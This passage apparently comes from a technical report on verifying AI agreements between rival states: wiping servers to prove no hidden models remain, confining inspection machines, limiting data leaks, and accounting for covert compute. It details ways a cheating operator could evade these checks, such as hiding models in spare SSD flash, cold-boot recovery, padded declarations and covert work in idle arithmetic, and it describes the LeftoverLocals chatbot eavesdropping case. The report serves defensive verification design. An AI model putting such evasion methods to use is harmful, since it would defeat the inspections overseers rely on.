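Amodo Design calls a one-millisecond deadline a safe overestimate, because reading a label from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast data-centre switches add only microseconds. This is correct against a cheater who recomputes labels, since a real deadline could be much shorter and would leave the cheater time for fewer hashes.

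A long deadline gives a cheater time to get help. Within a millisecond, a cheater could query a neighbouring server hundreds of times, or consult a helper in another building. An SSD in the same server could also answer in time, and the verifier would mistake its reply for one from DRAM. The 43-minute wipe therefore meets the distant-helper condition of Bursuc and colleagues only if every machine and disk within reach is either disconnected or also filled with prescribed data.

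A shorter deadline would also speed up the wipe. In 10 microseconds, the same CPU could calculate only 409 hashes, so a *γ* of 512 would be enough. If the rule about scaffolding holds for graphs that small, the machine would do about a third as much hashing, and the wipe would take roughly 14 minutes instead of 43.

The chosen *γ* is only 1.6 times *q*, so the guarantee fails if the prover has a chip that can calculate these hashes one after another 1.6 times as fast as the AMD processor. A state could probably build one, although it would have to get the chip past the inspectors. Doubling *γ* to 131,072 would protect against a faster chip and add only about 13% to the hashing.

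The GPU could help the CPU to cheat, so the engineers give each processor the hash function it calculates best, so that neither gains much by taking over the other's work. Their argument is stronger for the DRAM than for the HBM. GPUs get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once, which doesn't help on a sequential path, and a CPU core often completes a single calculation sooner. But to exceed the GPU's limit of 32,768 hashes per millisecond, a CPU core would have to finish a BLAKE3 hash every 31 nanoseconds. That seems unlikely given how slow BLAKE3 was on the CPU, but it would be easy to test directly.

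The test should also use a GB200 tray, because the experiments used H200 cards connected over PCIe, the usual link between a processor and its add-on cards. NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)* explains that the CPU and GPU in a GB200 system can each directly address the other's memory, which is impossible over PCIe. In a GB200 tray, one processor could therefore assist the other without first copying data across. The tray's CPUs are also of a different make, with different hash rates, so the 43 minutes could rise or fall.

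### Telling memories apart by their speed

If the verifier could time the answers precisely enough, it could rule out help from other servers without disconnecting anything. A local DRAM read takes about 100 nanoseconds, and contacting another server adds one to two microseconds.

Whether the verifier can detect that difference depends on the timing noise. Cankaya estimates the noise at tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds if the server answers through a fast path that bypasses the normal operating-system software. In one benchmark of the connection between network card and processor, 99.9% of the timings fell within 80 nanoseconds of each other. The delay from the detour would then be about ten times the noise. The prover can't avoid the detour by fetching the right data in advance, because it can't predict the question and its full memory has no room to store guesses.

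No known work has demonstrated this between two servers. Earlier systems mostly put the timer very close to the memory. One scheme for mobile devices used a SIM card inside the device as the timer, rather than a base station, because timings over the network varied too much. In a data centre, each switch between the timer and the server could add noise, and researchers have not measured how much.

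The timer's position also determines how much memory the verifier has to wipe together. Cankaya groups memories into response-time domains, within which response times are too similar for the timer to distinguish. One timer per server would give small domains but would be expensive. One timer per group of closely linked GPUs should cost far less than the hardware it checks, but in a GB200 system that group can be the entire rack, and a timer at the rack's edge might not be able to distinguish one tray's memory from another's.

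### Why everything has to be wiped at once

If the verifier wipes the 18 trays of a rack one after another, a prover can hide a 200 GB model in the last tray, wait until the first is clean, and copy the model there before the verifier reaches the last. The copy takes four seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. The same trick works between two disks, or between memory and disk in a single server.

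The verifier therefore has to fill every place the data could move to before it asks the first question, and the fill has to stay there until the last answer. Within one server this is fairly simple. The machine labels all its memory and disks, and the verifier picks locations at random from the whole set. Across a data centre, it means taking all the connected machines out of service together. Disconnecting the trays from each other during the wipe would stop them from sharing answers, but a tray that has passed must stay disconnected until all the others have passed.

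The interruption may be tolerable if only working memory is wiped, since a 43-minute wipe every day takes up 3% of the servers' time. The questions add little time if the verifier prepares the answers in advance. About 4,700 questions give a 95% chance of exposing a cheater who has kept 1 GiB of a tray's 1.7 TB, and at one millisecond each they take about five seconds. Working out the right answers takes longer, because the verifier has to build the chunk that contains each label. This would take around an hour on one thread at the measured rate, but the verifier can do it in parallel, while the machine is filling its memory or even earlier.

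### The disk problem

Disks are much slower to fill. Amodo Design tested a 1 TB SSD with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second, which would fill it in about four minutes. After about 12 GiB, the speed dropped sharply and fluctuated between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Many SSDs have a small, fast area that absorbs new data, and they slow down once it is full. The test averaged 160 MiB per second over the whole disk, and at that speed filling 15 TB would take nearly 25 hours.

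The 25 hours apply to the disks of a single system, but a whole rack need not take longer, because every tray can write to its own disks at the same time. The estimate assumes that one tray fills its disks one after another. If the 15 TB were split equally across four disks and the tray could write to all of them at once, the time would fall to about six hours. Server disks designed for continuous writing may also write much faster than the one tested. At a sustained 4,000 MB per second, 15 TB would take about an hour.

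At that point, calculating the labels could become the slowest step. Under the scaffolding rule with a *γ* of 65,536, each 32-byte label takes about 520 hashes. Supplying even 160 MiB per second would require 2.7 billion hashes per second, about 67 times the rate in the 62-hour calculation. The engineers plan to test writing to several disks in parallel and, if necessary, to compute the disks' hashes on the GPU.

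Streaming random data from outside avoids the calculation. But the estimate of two to three hours for a rack covers only the transfer over the link, and the disks would still have to write the data. The figure of 500 TB for a rack is also hard to reconcile with the disk estimate. Eighteen trays with 15 TB of disk each hold 270 TB, and working memory adds only about 30 TB, so the rack figure must assume larger disks or include other equipment.

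For working memory alone, streaming looks much better than the comparison in the post suggests. A single 400-gigabit link could deliver the rack's 30 TB in about ten minutes. If each tray had such a link to a source of random data, its 1.7 TB would arrive in 34 seconds, compared with 43 minutes to generate the fill on the machine. The verifier wouldn't need to store the data because it could regenerate any block from a secret key. A cheater without the key could not recompute a missing block, so the deadline would only have to rule out helpers.

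### What survives a wipe

Some software has to stay in memory to carry out the wipe. Amodo Design expects that a minimal version of Linux will keep the total memory that cannot be wiped under 1 GiB, though it has yet to slim down the GPU drivers. The verifier could ask for the contents of this memory too, but software is predictable and compressible, which attackers have already exploited on sensors. If the limit applies to each tray, an attacker could hide up to 18 GiB in a rack, enough for a model with nine billion weights at two bytes each.

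Filling the HBM does not prove that the GPU's caches and registers are empty. Network cards and switches also have their own memory, and some of the cards are small computers with gigabytes of it. The engineers list the switches among the devices they don't yet know how to wipe.

Firmware, the built-in software that controls a component, sits in chips that a normal wipe never touches. Slides from the Southern California Linux Expo (2026) describe an attacker who takes over the GPU card and keeps control even after reboots and a fresh install of the operating system. Firmware chips hold little data, so they are a poor place to keep a large model. But altered firmware could misreport how much memory a device has, which would undermine the test.

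That risk is greatest with SSDs. Flash memory cannot overwrite data in place, so the drive's controller writes new data to fresh cells, marks the old ones as obsolete and erases them later. To keep fresh cells available, the drive contains more flash than its advertised capacity, and the server cannot address the surplus. Overwriting the entire visible drive may therefore leave old data behind even when nobody is cheating.

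Ordinary data destruction has stronger methods than overwriting. A talk at the Flash Memory Summit (2019) listed the three levels set by NIST, the US standards institute: clear (overwriting), purge and destroy. Purging usually depends on the disk's controller to carry out a command. e-siber's blog post *SSDs Don't Actually Delete the Data You Think They're Deleting* cites a 2011 university study in which many consumer SSDs failed to carry out such commands correctly. The post recommends encrypting the disk from the start and destroying the key when the data needs to be erased. That works for owners who want their own data gone, but a verifier can't tell whether the prover has kept a copy of the key.

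### One gibibyte or 110 terabytes?

The spare cells explain an apparent contradiction about how much a wipe leaves behind. Amodo Design expects less than 1 GiB, but its table of the memory in a GB200 system has a column for memory that cannot be wiped. If the figures in that column are per device, they add up to about 110 TB for a rack.

The gibibyte is what the operating system and drivers occupy in memory that the server can address. The 110 TB is almost entirely spare flash, which a prover could use only by reprogramming the disk controllers. The smaller number is probably closer to the real amount of hidden space if the threat is malware on an honest company's servers. But if a state owns the disks and has skilled engineers, the verifier has to assume the larger one, which is room for 550 models of 200 GB each. Asking more questions doesn't help, because a cheater with that much hidden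 space can store the entire prescribed fill and answer every question correctly.

A rack with local disks therefore can't be provably wiped against such an opponent, no matter how fast its disks are, unless inspectors can establish how much flash the disks really contain and what their controllers do.

### Ways around the disks

The most promising remedy is to keep disks out of the racks. The trays would start up over the network, as the Raspberry Pi did, and load their models from a separate bank of storage. This would remove the day-long wait and the 110 TB, leaving the 43-minute estimate for working memory. Nobody could wipe the disks in the storage bank, but the verifier could monitor the links between the bank and the racks, and allow only approved model weights back into the racks after a wipe. Otherwise, the prover could save its hidden work in the bank and reload it. It is not yet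 clear how much AI services would slow down without local disks, and Amodo Design lists the design of such a data centre as an open question.

Once the disks are gone, cutting the power can clear HBM, DRAM, caches and the working memory of network cards without any hashing. However, DRAM, including HBM, stores each bit as an electric charge, which can take seconds to drain after the power goes, or minutes if someone has cooled the chips. In a cold boot attack, an intruder restarts the machine quickly and reads what is left. The verifier would therefore have to control the power supply, check for hidden batteries and keep the machines off for long enough. It could then fill the memory as well, in case something had survived in firmware or another permanent store. The power cut clears the volatile memory that the fill can't reach, and the fill tests whether the main memory is really free.

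Random data could also come from inside the data centre. Racks already exchange data over a fast internal network during training, and the verifier could connect a few of its own servers to it. These servers would pick racks at random, fill their memory with random data and ask for samples back. If each rack can receive roughly 4 TB per second, which is a guess, filling 30 TB would take under ten seconds, provided the verifier's servers could generate random data that fast. The prover may object to having untrusted equipment on its fastest network, so each side would need to monitor traffic in both directions.

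Amodo Design also plans to look into partial wipes, which would cover only some of a system at a time and keep the rest in service. On their own, partial wipes would let a cheating prover move its files to whichever part is not being wiped. They could work if the verifier also asks timed questions about the part still in use, which should be full of declared contents such as model weights. However, weights can be compressed somewhat without loss, so a prover could free up some space there and still answer correctly.

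## How is the operator's confidential data cleared after an inspection?

The safest approach is to never let the machines that read the data leave the prover's building, and to destroy their storage when the inspections end. Wiping the machines between samples also helps, but it gives the prover less assurance than the same wipe would give a verifier, because the verifier supplies the machines and a few kilobytes of hidden memory would be enough to steal something valuable.

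### One sample's path through the evaluation environment

Suppose the verifier wants to check one answer that a model gave a customer last month. It sends the hash of the recorded answer into the evaluation environment through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction. Cankaya suggests giving the sending end a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end a sensor but no laser. The prover also watches the fibre on both sides of the diode for light going the wrong way.

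The prover then supplies the plaintext that matches the hash, a label identifying the data, and the settings needed to repeat the calculation exactly. Optical splitters copy all this to the three parties' computer clusters, each with its own air gap. The clusters come from different suppliers and run different software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all three.

Each cluster checks the data against the hash, reruns the model and screens the result for forbidden uses. Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complex to trust, so Cankaya has a small, simple processor control them. This processor gives the chips the inputs but not the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip cannot pass the check by copying that answer.

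Nothing leaves until the clusters reach the same verdict. If the sample passes, the output can be as short as the hash the verifier sent in. The prover's equipment converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. It can also send the output on at random times so that the timing carries no message. A copy returns to the verifier's cluster, which confirms that the prover has not altered the result.

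After an inspection, the verifier's cluster still holds the customer's conversation and the model's weights. Cankaya's draft applies memory wiping to the prover's servers but includes no step for clearing the verifier's cluster. Any description of that step is therefore an inference from how people clear other equipment.

### Why deleting the data is not enough

Deleting a file usually removes only the system's record of where the file is. Data in working memory can also remain after the program that used it ends, until another program overwrites it.

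*LeftoverLocals* (2024), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that on several makes of GPU, one program could read data that another had left in local memory, a small, fast workspace on the chip. In the test, one program filled the local memory with a known number, and a second program read the memory without writing to it first. The researchers tried this on 11 devices from seven manufacturers and recovered the number on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google found the same fault in some GPUs made by Imagination.

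The researchers then used the fault to eavesdrop on a chatbot. On an AMD gaming card running a model with seven billion weights, each query leaked about 181 MB. The leaked data included enough of the weights to identify which public model the victim was using, so an attacker could download the rest. The attacker then needed only the 4 KB of data entering the model's last layer to repeat the final calculation and recover the text. The researchers had simplified the demonstration by replacing one routine in the chatbot software with their own.

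Apple fixed the fault in its newer chips, and Qualcomm and Imagination released patches. NVIDIA and Arm reported that their devices were not affected. AMD's bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes an operating mode that runs only one program on the GPU at a time and clears the GPU's registers between programs. The mode is off by default, and AMD expects it to reduce performance. Turning it on would barely slow an evaluation machine that handles one sample at a time.

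Such fixes protect the prover from an honest verifier's mistakes, but not from a dishonest verifier, which can write software that deliberately keeps a copy of the data.

### What the erasure standards offer

NIST revised its guidelines for erasing storage in September 2025. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, distinguish the three levels in the draft from that July by the recovery attempts that each must withstand:

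| Level | Recovery it must prevent | Condition of the device afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple attempts through the device's normal interface | Usable |
| Purge | Attempts with the best laboratory techniques | Possibly reusable |
| Destroy | Attempts with the best laboratory techniques | Unable to store data |

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that a state has access to such laboratories, so clearing would not be enough if the verifier could take the equipment home. They advise against overwriting a disk many times, once a common practice, because it adds very little protection.

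In the evaluation environment, the prover can't trust a disk's built-in purge command to erase its data, because the party that supplied the disk may be the one trying to steal that data. A company retiring its own disks may be willing to trust these commands.

The remaining option is to destroy the storage. The draft recommends shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, because storage has become so dense that some destructive methods may no longer work. The other methods it lists are melting, burning and breaking the material down completely, for example with acid.

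A treaty would still need its own standard. NIST's guidelines do not cover national security systems without special approval. According to NIST's announcement of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the new version leaves most technical details to an industry standard, specifications from the US National Security Agency (NSA), or another standard that the organisation has approved. A rival state is unlikely to accept the NSA's specifications for erasing its confidential data.

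### Running the proof of erasure in reverse

The prover could test the verifier's machine with a proof of secure erasure, reversing the usual roles by sending the random data and asking for it back. This is an inference from existing protocols, and no published design appears to propose it.

Some conditions are better than on the prover's servers. The machine serves no customers, so it can stay out of service for as long as the test takes. It also sits behind an air gap in the prover's building, which makes it hard for an outside helper to answer on its behalf. This holds only if the prover fills all three clusters at the same time or disconnects them from each other.

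The prover can also use the simplest and strongest protocol, in which the machine returns the entire fill. For a cluster with 30 TB of working memory and no disks, this would take about ten minutes each way over a 400-gigabit link. It would almost certainly expose a machine that had kept even 16 bytes of old data. Random questions are much less sensitive, since the prover would need to ask about 90 million to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1 MB of the fill was missing. The returned data should go only to the prover, over a link that the verifier cannot read.

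The wiping software stays in memory, and the gibibyte that Amodo Design allows for it could hold about 180,000 documents of a thousand words each. The prover would need a much smaller wiping program, preferably stored in memory that the machine cannot write to.

The prover also has to know how much memory the machine has. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and a state could hide a smaller store inside a chip. A machine with hidden storage would return the whole fill correctly and still keep the sample. The reversed proof is therefore good at catching ordinary leftover data and careless cheating, but it isn't enough to justify letting the machine leave the building.

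### When to clear, confine or destroy

Clearing is most useful between samples. A machine that keeps data from every sample could combine information from many customers, or leak one record slowly over months of later checks. A full wipe after each sample would take too long if the verifier checks thousands a day, so the parties could wipe after each small batch instead.

Repairs are an easily overlooked way for confidential data to leak. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that storage often leaves an organisation's control when equipment goes to a vendor for repair or when staff swap parts between systems. Technicians who repair hardware in an evaluation environment should bring in new parts but never take the used ones away. The prover can store the old parts under guard or destroy them.

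This rule makes it harder for the verifier to check whether the prover has tampered with the verifier's machines. Normally the verifier would take a few of them back to its own laboratory. It could instead examine them inside the facility, with the prover's guards present, but without most of its instruments. The prover can inspect the machines more freely before they have read any data. For instance, the verifier could deliver ten identical computers, and the prover could choose at random which to install and which to take apart.

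Confinement protects the data between these events. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that use strict partitions, data diodes and limited physical access to protect AI models from the most capable states, and concludes that builders could start with proven technology. Those facilities are meant to keep an enemy out. An evaluation environment must also contain a machine the enemy built, which is harder, although the space to guard is much smaller.

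Confinement also affects how many environments a country needs. If every data centre had its own, confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form, but the prover would have more places to guard. A few shared environments would be easier to protect, but the prover would have to move its secrets between sites, and Cankaya does not settle which transfer method the authorities would accept.

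### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is using it. The processor creates a sealed area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three main properties: the rest of the machine cannot read the TEE's memory, nobody can use debugging tools inside it, and the hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it has loaded. Some AI chips, including NVIDIA's H100, can extend this protection to the GPU.

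In an inspection, the prover could release a sample's decryption key only after receiving an attestation that the machine was running an agreed program. If both sides had checked that the program kept no copies, the attestation would give the prover evidence about what the machine did with the data before the wipe, whereas a wipe alone shows only that the memory is now full of something else.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains why this evidence may not satisfy rival states. The attestation depends on keys that the chip's manufacturer controls. Anyone who obtains such a key, or can certify a new one, can sign a false attestation without having the chip. Someone with physical access can also try to read secrets from the connection between the processor and its memory. Other attacks have exploited the way processors guess which instructions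 come next, or lowered a chip's voltage until it made errors that revealed secrets.

Manufacturers can patch many individual flaws, so Gloria Z considers the lack of a way to audit the hardware the biggest problem. Outsiders can't inspect how a company designed and made a modern chip. If the manufacturer is in the verifier's country, the prover has to assume that the verifier's government can influence it. The verifier has to make the same assumption about the prover's government if the manufacturer is in the prover's country.

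An AI company and a domestic auditor could use confidential computing as their main safeguard, because they can usually trust the same chipmaker and neither is likely to attack a processor in a laboratory. Between rival states, it should be an extra layer inside an environment that would still be safe if confidential computing failed.

### How nuclear inspectors dealt with the problem

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. A radiation measurement can confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but it can also reveal how the warhead works. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which take the measurement and show the inspector only the conclusion.

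Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built the CIVET prototype in the early 1990s. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001), a joint American and Russian study, reports that its computer had a single, custom-made digital circuit board. The computer processed the detector's data with software that both sides had developed, and gave inspectors only a go or no-go result. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* reports that the US Department of Energy used CIVET in warhead verification exercises. A similar system, TRIS, used custom hardware for one task, analysing a compressed radiation spectrum in isolation.

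These systems are a good precedent for restricting what comes out, but a weaker one for clearing data, because they had so little to clear. A radiation spectrum is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers and fits in tens of kilobytes, whereas a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte or more. Engineers could search one simple board for every place where data might remain. An evaluation cluster has far more such places, and the work it does changes whenever the verifier loads new screening software.

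### How much could still get out

Even a perfect wipe cannot protect data that the machine has already sent out. The verifier's cluster could leak data by deliberately giving a wrong verdict. The clusters would then disagree and produce no result, and the verifier would learn something from that. Cankaya counts each such fault as one bit of leaked information and wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults are acceptable.

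A rare fault can carry more than one bit, because the verifier also learns which check failed. If the cluster fails at most one check in every 1,000, it can choose among 1,001 patterns (one for each check, and one for no fault at all), which gives

log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits

At 3,000 checks a day, this adds up to about 30 bits a day. The leak is tiny compared with a side channel of one kilobit per second, which is around the limit that Cankaya considers realistic for the prover's servers. At that rate, copying a trillion weights of eight bits each would take

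*t* = (10¹² × 8) / 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds

or about 250 years. Short secrets would take much less time:

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 kilobit per second | At 30 bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion 8-bit weights | 8 trillion | 250 years | 730 million years |
| The same model, compressed a hundredfold | 80 billion | 2.5 years | 7 million years |
| A page describing a new training method | 24,000 | 24 seconds | 2.2 years |
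| A customer's prompt of 100 words | 4,800 | 5 seconds | 160 days |
| An encryption key | 256 | a quarter of a second | 9 days |

The weights are therefore fairly safe from slow leaks, but a slow leak could still expose the ideas behind them. If the verifier already has an encrypted copy of the model, the key to it can be worth as much as the model itself.

A cluster can leak a customer's prompt over 160 days only if it stores the prompt for that long. If the prover can wipe the cluster after every sample, the cluster can fail only the check it is running at the time, which reveals at most one bit about that prompt. Wiping does not protect the weights or the prover's software in the same way, because the prover has to reload them for the next sample and the cluster can then resume leaking them where it left off.

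Honest verdicts also reveal information. Cankaya's environment can run any screening program, and a program could test whether a particular bit of the weights is a one. Both parties therefore have to approve and sign each program before it runs, and the prover should also limit how often the verifier can check the same record.

### Should the prover accept a checker that the verifier trusts?

A state could reasonably refuse to let a rival's computer read its most valuable secrets, because it would have no way to prove that the computer has no hidden memory or transmitter. The rival might need to succeed only once, for a few seconds, to learn something that took years to discover. If the state found out later, it could end the agreement but could not undo the leak.

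One reply is to restrict the output further, so that the environment reports only how many of the day's checks failed. If the agreement allows up to three faults a day, each report has four possible values and carries two bits instead of 30. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would then take at least 128 days. However, the verifier would learn of a failed check later, and inspectors would have to find the record concerned without naming it outside the building. Data could also still leak through radio signals or power lines, which the prover needs physical shielding to prevent.

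Another option is to rerun the work only on computers that the prover trusts. The verifier would see only hashes of the inputs and outputs, never the data itself, so there would be nothing to clear. But it could not be sure which program the computers ran. It could still limit how much data and computing time the prover may use to reproduce each output. A prompt of a million tokens (word fragments) takes up a few megabytes, while the saved state of a trillion-parameter model in training takes up more than 10 TB, so a tight limit might rule out training. The verifier still could not tell whether the prover was using an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

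Zero-knowledge proofs could check the program without exposing the data. They require heavy computation, but checking only a sample of requests makes this more manageable. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Those GPUs would make up 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000 chips. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs, if the trend from small models continues.

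Two problems remain with the proofs. Most current systems keep the weights secret but reveal the model's architecture, which may be one of the things the prover most wants to protect. They also calculate with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round fractions at every step, so the results differ slightly from the recorded ones. Nobody has yet shown how to reproduce that rounding inside a proof efficiently enough for a large model. Until someone does, a state that can't risk leaking even a page of text would have to insist on its own computers, and its rival would have to accept an agreement that covers less.

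## How does resource accounting compare declared work with what the hardware could do?

Resource accounting works by subtraction. The verifier starts with the most work the hardware could have done in a given period and subtracts the declared work it has checked. The remainder is the most that the prover could have done in secret:

covert work ≤ capacity − verified declared work

A large gap between the hardware's capacity and the declared work doesn't prove cheating, because idle hardware leaves the same gap as hidden work. The gap isn't a reliable upper limit on hidden work if the verifier underestimates the capacity or counts declared work that never ran.

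### Four columns and a moving capacity

Cankaya suggests simulating how fully the declared work would occupy the hardware, then comparing the result with the tokens or training updates the hardware produced. The simulation would cover arithmetic, memory volume and memory bandwidth. Network traffic, which the taps record, is a natural fourth resource to include. Each resource has to be counted separately because a server can exhaust one while barely using another. Covert work needs some of each at the same time, so the scarcest resource limits it.

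A chip's arithmetic capacity depends on the number format. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, an NVIDIA A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes up half the time, covert 8-bit work in the other half could perform as many operations as 16-bit work would in the full period. The verifier should therefore convert the unaccounted capacity into machine time and assume that covert work uses the fastest suitable format.

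The manufacturer could be colluding with the prover, so its published speed may be wrong too. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips or, for more precision, taking some apart and scanning their circuits.

### One hour on eight chips

As an illustration, take a server with eight chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. In one hour, the server can do

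8 × 10^15 × 3,600 ≈ 2.9 × 10^19 operations

Suppose the prover declares that the server produced 10^8 tokens with a 70-billion-weight dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. A standard approximation is two operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition:

2 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 1.4 × 10^19 operations

The declared work accounts for about half the capacity. (The approximation leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which becomes substantial in texts of tens of thousands of tokens.)

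The other half is not evidence of cheating, because the chips have to read all the weights from HBM to generate a token, and their arithmetic circuits often sit idle while they wait. Servers waste less time if they handle many requests in one batch, since the chips can then read the weights once for all of them.

Assume that this server handles 256 requests at a time and that the weights take up 140 GB. Each request has 500 tokens of text so far on average, and for each of those tokens the chips also read back about 0.33 MB of stored intermediate results. The memory traffic per generated token is then

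140 GB / 256 + 500 × 0.33 MB ≈ 0.71 GB

or about 71,000 TB for all 10^8 tokens. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the memory bandwidth of an NVIDIA H100 at about 3 TB per second, so eight such chips could move 86,400 TB in an hour. The table assumes 80 GB of HBM per chip and one 400-gigabit network link. The 200 bytes of traffic per token come from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which uses them as a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

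| Column | Available in the hour | Used by declared work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.9 × 10^19 operations | 1.4 × 10^19 operations | 49% |
| Memory volume | 640 GB | 182 GB | 28% |
| Memory bandwidth | 86,400 TB | 71,000 TB | 82% |
| Network traffic | 180 TB | 20 GB | 0.01% |

The bandwidth column shows why an honest server would leave so much arithmetic unused. The bandwidth limit also restricts covert work. The chips reach full speed in both arithmetic and memory traffic at about 333 operations per byte. Covert work with that ratio would run out of bandwidth after using only 18% of the arithmetic capacity, although 51% is spare. Covert work could exceed 18% by reusing data inside the chip, as the large matrix multiplications that make up most of training can, but it would need to do almost 1,000 operations per byte moved to use all the spare arithmetic.

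In the memory column, the declared work leaves 458 GB free. Training commonly takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, so that is enough to train a model with about 29 billion weights. The network link is almost unused, so its capacity doesn't help the verifier detect covert work. But a tap records the traffic that passed, and the verifier can compare that with the declared 20 GB.

These shares depend on the mix of work. The example assumes that the model generated every token, but most tokens a service handles belong to prompts. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* cites usage data averaging about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 generated tokens per request. A model can process a whole prompt in one pass, so it reads the weights far less often than when it generates tokens one at a time. With this mix, the same 10^8 tokens would use about 30% of the bandwidth, while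 the arithmetic share would stay at 49%.

The server could still have been busy for most of the hour. At full speed, the arithmetic for the prompts takes about 26 minutes and the memory traffic for generating the answers takes about 17, for a total of 43 minutes if they run one after the other. The verifier therefore has to find the limiting resource for each type of work and add up the times. Even then, a cheater could do covert arithmetic during the 17 minutes when the declared work is waiting for memory. The covert work would have little memory available, because the weights and the longer requests would fill about 97% of the HBM.

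### How small does the remainder have to be?

The post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, at least one of which its author would need in place to be confident that checks on inference would slow training substantially. One is a proof of work or memory that accounts for more than 95% of computation. The author knew of no prototype that had reached any of the three thresholds.

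In Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 chips, even 5% equals the full capacity of 10,000 chips. If each chip did 10^15 operations per second and covert training ran at 40% of that speed, the training could do about 10^25 operations in a month. After ten months it would reach 10^26, the threshold above which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model. In practice, the prover would have to gather this capacity from gaps on many busy servers, which is much less efficient than training on 10,000 idle chips.

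### Three ways to do compute accounting

Compute accounting is difficult mainly because nobody can simply read off how fast a chip is calculating. A chip may achieve anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Baker and colleagues propose three methods.

**Counting chip-hours.** The verifier counts the hours during which chips were active and estimates how many of those hours the declared work needed:

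chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the work achieves. In the example, each chip-hour has a peak of 3.6 × 10^18 operations. The declared work accounts for 7.8 of the 8 chip-hours if the verifier assumes 50% utilisation, but only 4.3 if it assumes 90%. A high assumption is safer for the verifier, because a prover with unusually efficient software could otherwise finish early and use the saved time for undeclared work. But it also makes an ordinary, less efficient prover appear to have done undeclared work when it hasn't.

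To avoid such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation that operators achieve in practice on similar systems. They also suggest helping the prover reach that level, possibly with compensation. This would transfer some technology to a rival, but the gain is limited because training runs commonly achieve around 50% utilisation already.

The verifier estimates from physical measurements how many operations the chips carried out. It then has to allow for the difference between model operations, which are the distinct calculations the work requires, and hardware operations, which also include repeated calculations. In training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later.

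If a training step's forward pass takes one unit of computation and its backward pass takes two, chips that repeat the whole forward pass instead of storing its intermediate results do four units of hardware operations for three units of model operations. If a verifier allows this ratio of 4/3, a cheater can store the results and use a quarter of its hardware operations for covert work. The rules could forbid all repeats, but that would make training much less efficient. Inference normally involves no repeats, so this method suits it better.

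The measurements may also fit several explanations. Baker and colleagues describe two servers whose readings fit either of two tasks. The first server could have done 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and the second could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover declares 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. It actually runs B on the first and A on the second, which produces the declared results and leaves room for another 200 operations in secret. They propose accepting only declarations that assign the work to the servers efficiently.

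**Matching physical signatures.** The verifier counts a chip-hour as explained if its pattern of power use or data traffic matches that of work the verifier has checked. A cheater might compress the declared work into fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern. Inspectors' mistakes can also weaken the method. Kimpson found that a flawed set of reference recordings can make a monitor miss hidden training without causing false alarms that would reveal the flaw.

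### Work that was declared but never done

All three methods give the prover a reason to exaggerate. If a fifth of the declared tokens in the example were copies of stored answers, the prover would get credit for 2.8 × 10^18 operations that never took place, or about 10% of the server's capacity. Baker and colleagues consider several ways to inflate a declaration:

| Trick | Proposed reply |
|---|---|
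| Declare the same or nearly the same work several times | Search for near-duplicates and require the prover to reuse stored results |
| Submit a program padded with useless calculations, but skip them when running it | Have a compiler and an AI model look for unused calculations, and check whether the trained model is as good as its claimed training would predict |
| Declare a large model, but predict its answers by a cheaper method | Require intermediate values from inside the model, and recompute those as well |

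They consider padding the hardest trick to counter, because useless calculations can look like harmless inefficiency and AI developers often try unusual programs for good reasons. Padding that the prover really runs doesn't threaten the account, however wasteful it is, because it keeps the hardware busy.

Recomputation alone may miss padding and duplicates in the declared work. Even if the verifier reruns the declared program and gets the declared output, the prover may have skipped steps or run the program fewer times than it claimed. Intermediate values are better evidence because a shortcut that only predicts the final answer won't produce them. The prover can avoid storing them all by committing to a hash of the values at the model's last layer for the last token of a long text, which depend on almost all of the earlier calculation.

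Privacy exemptions could create another gap. Baker and colleagues discuss letting customers with little data vouch for their own use, so that the AI company doesn't have to store their data for inspection. These customers might not notice if the company served them a slightly smaller model, and the company could then declare the computation the larger model would have used.

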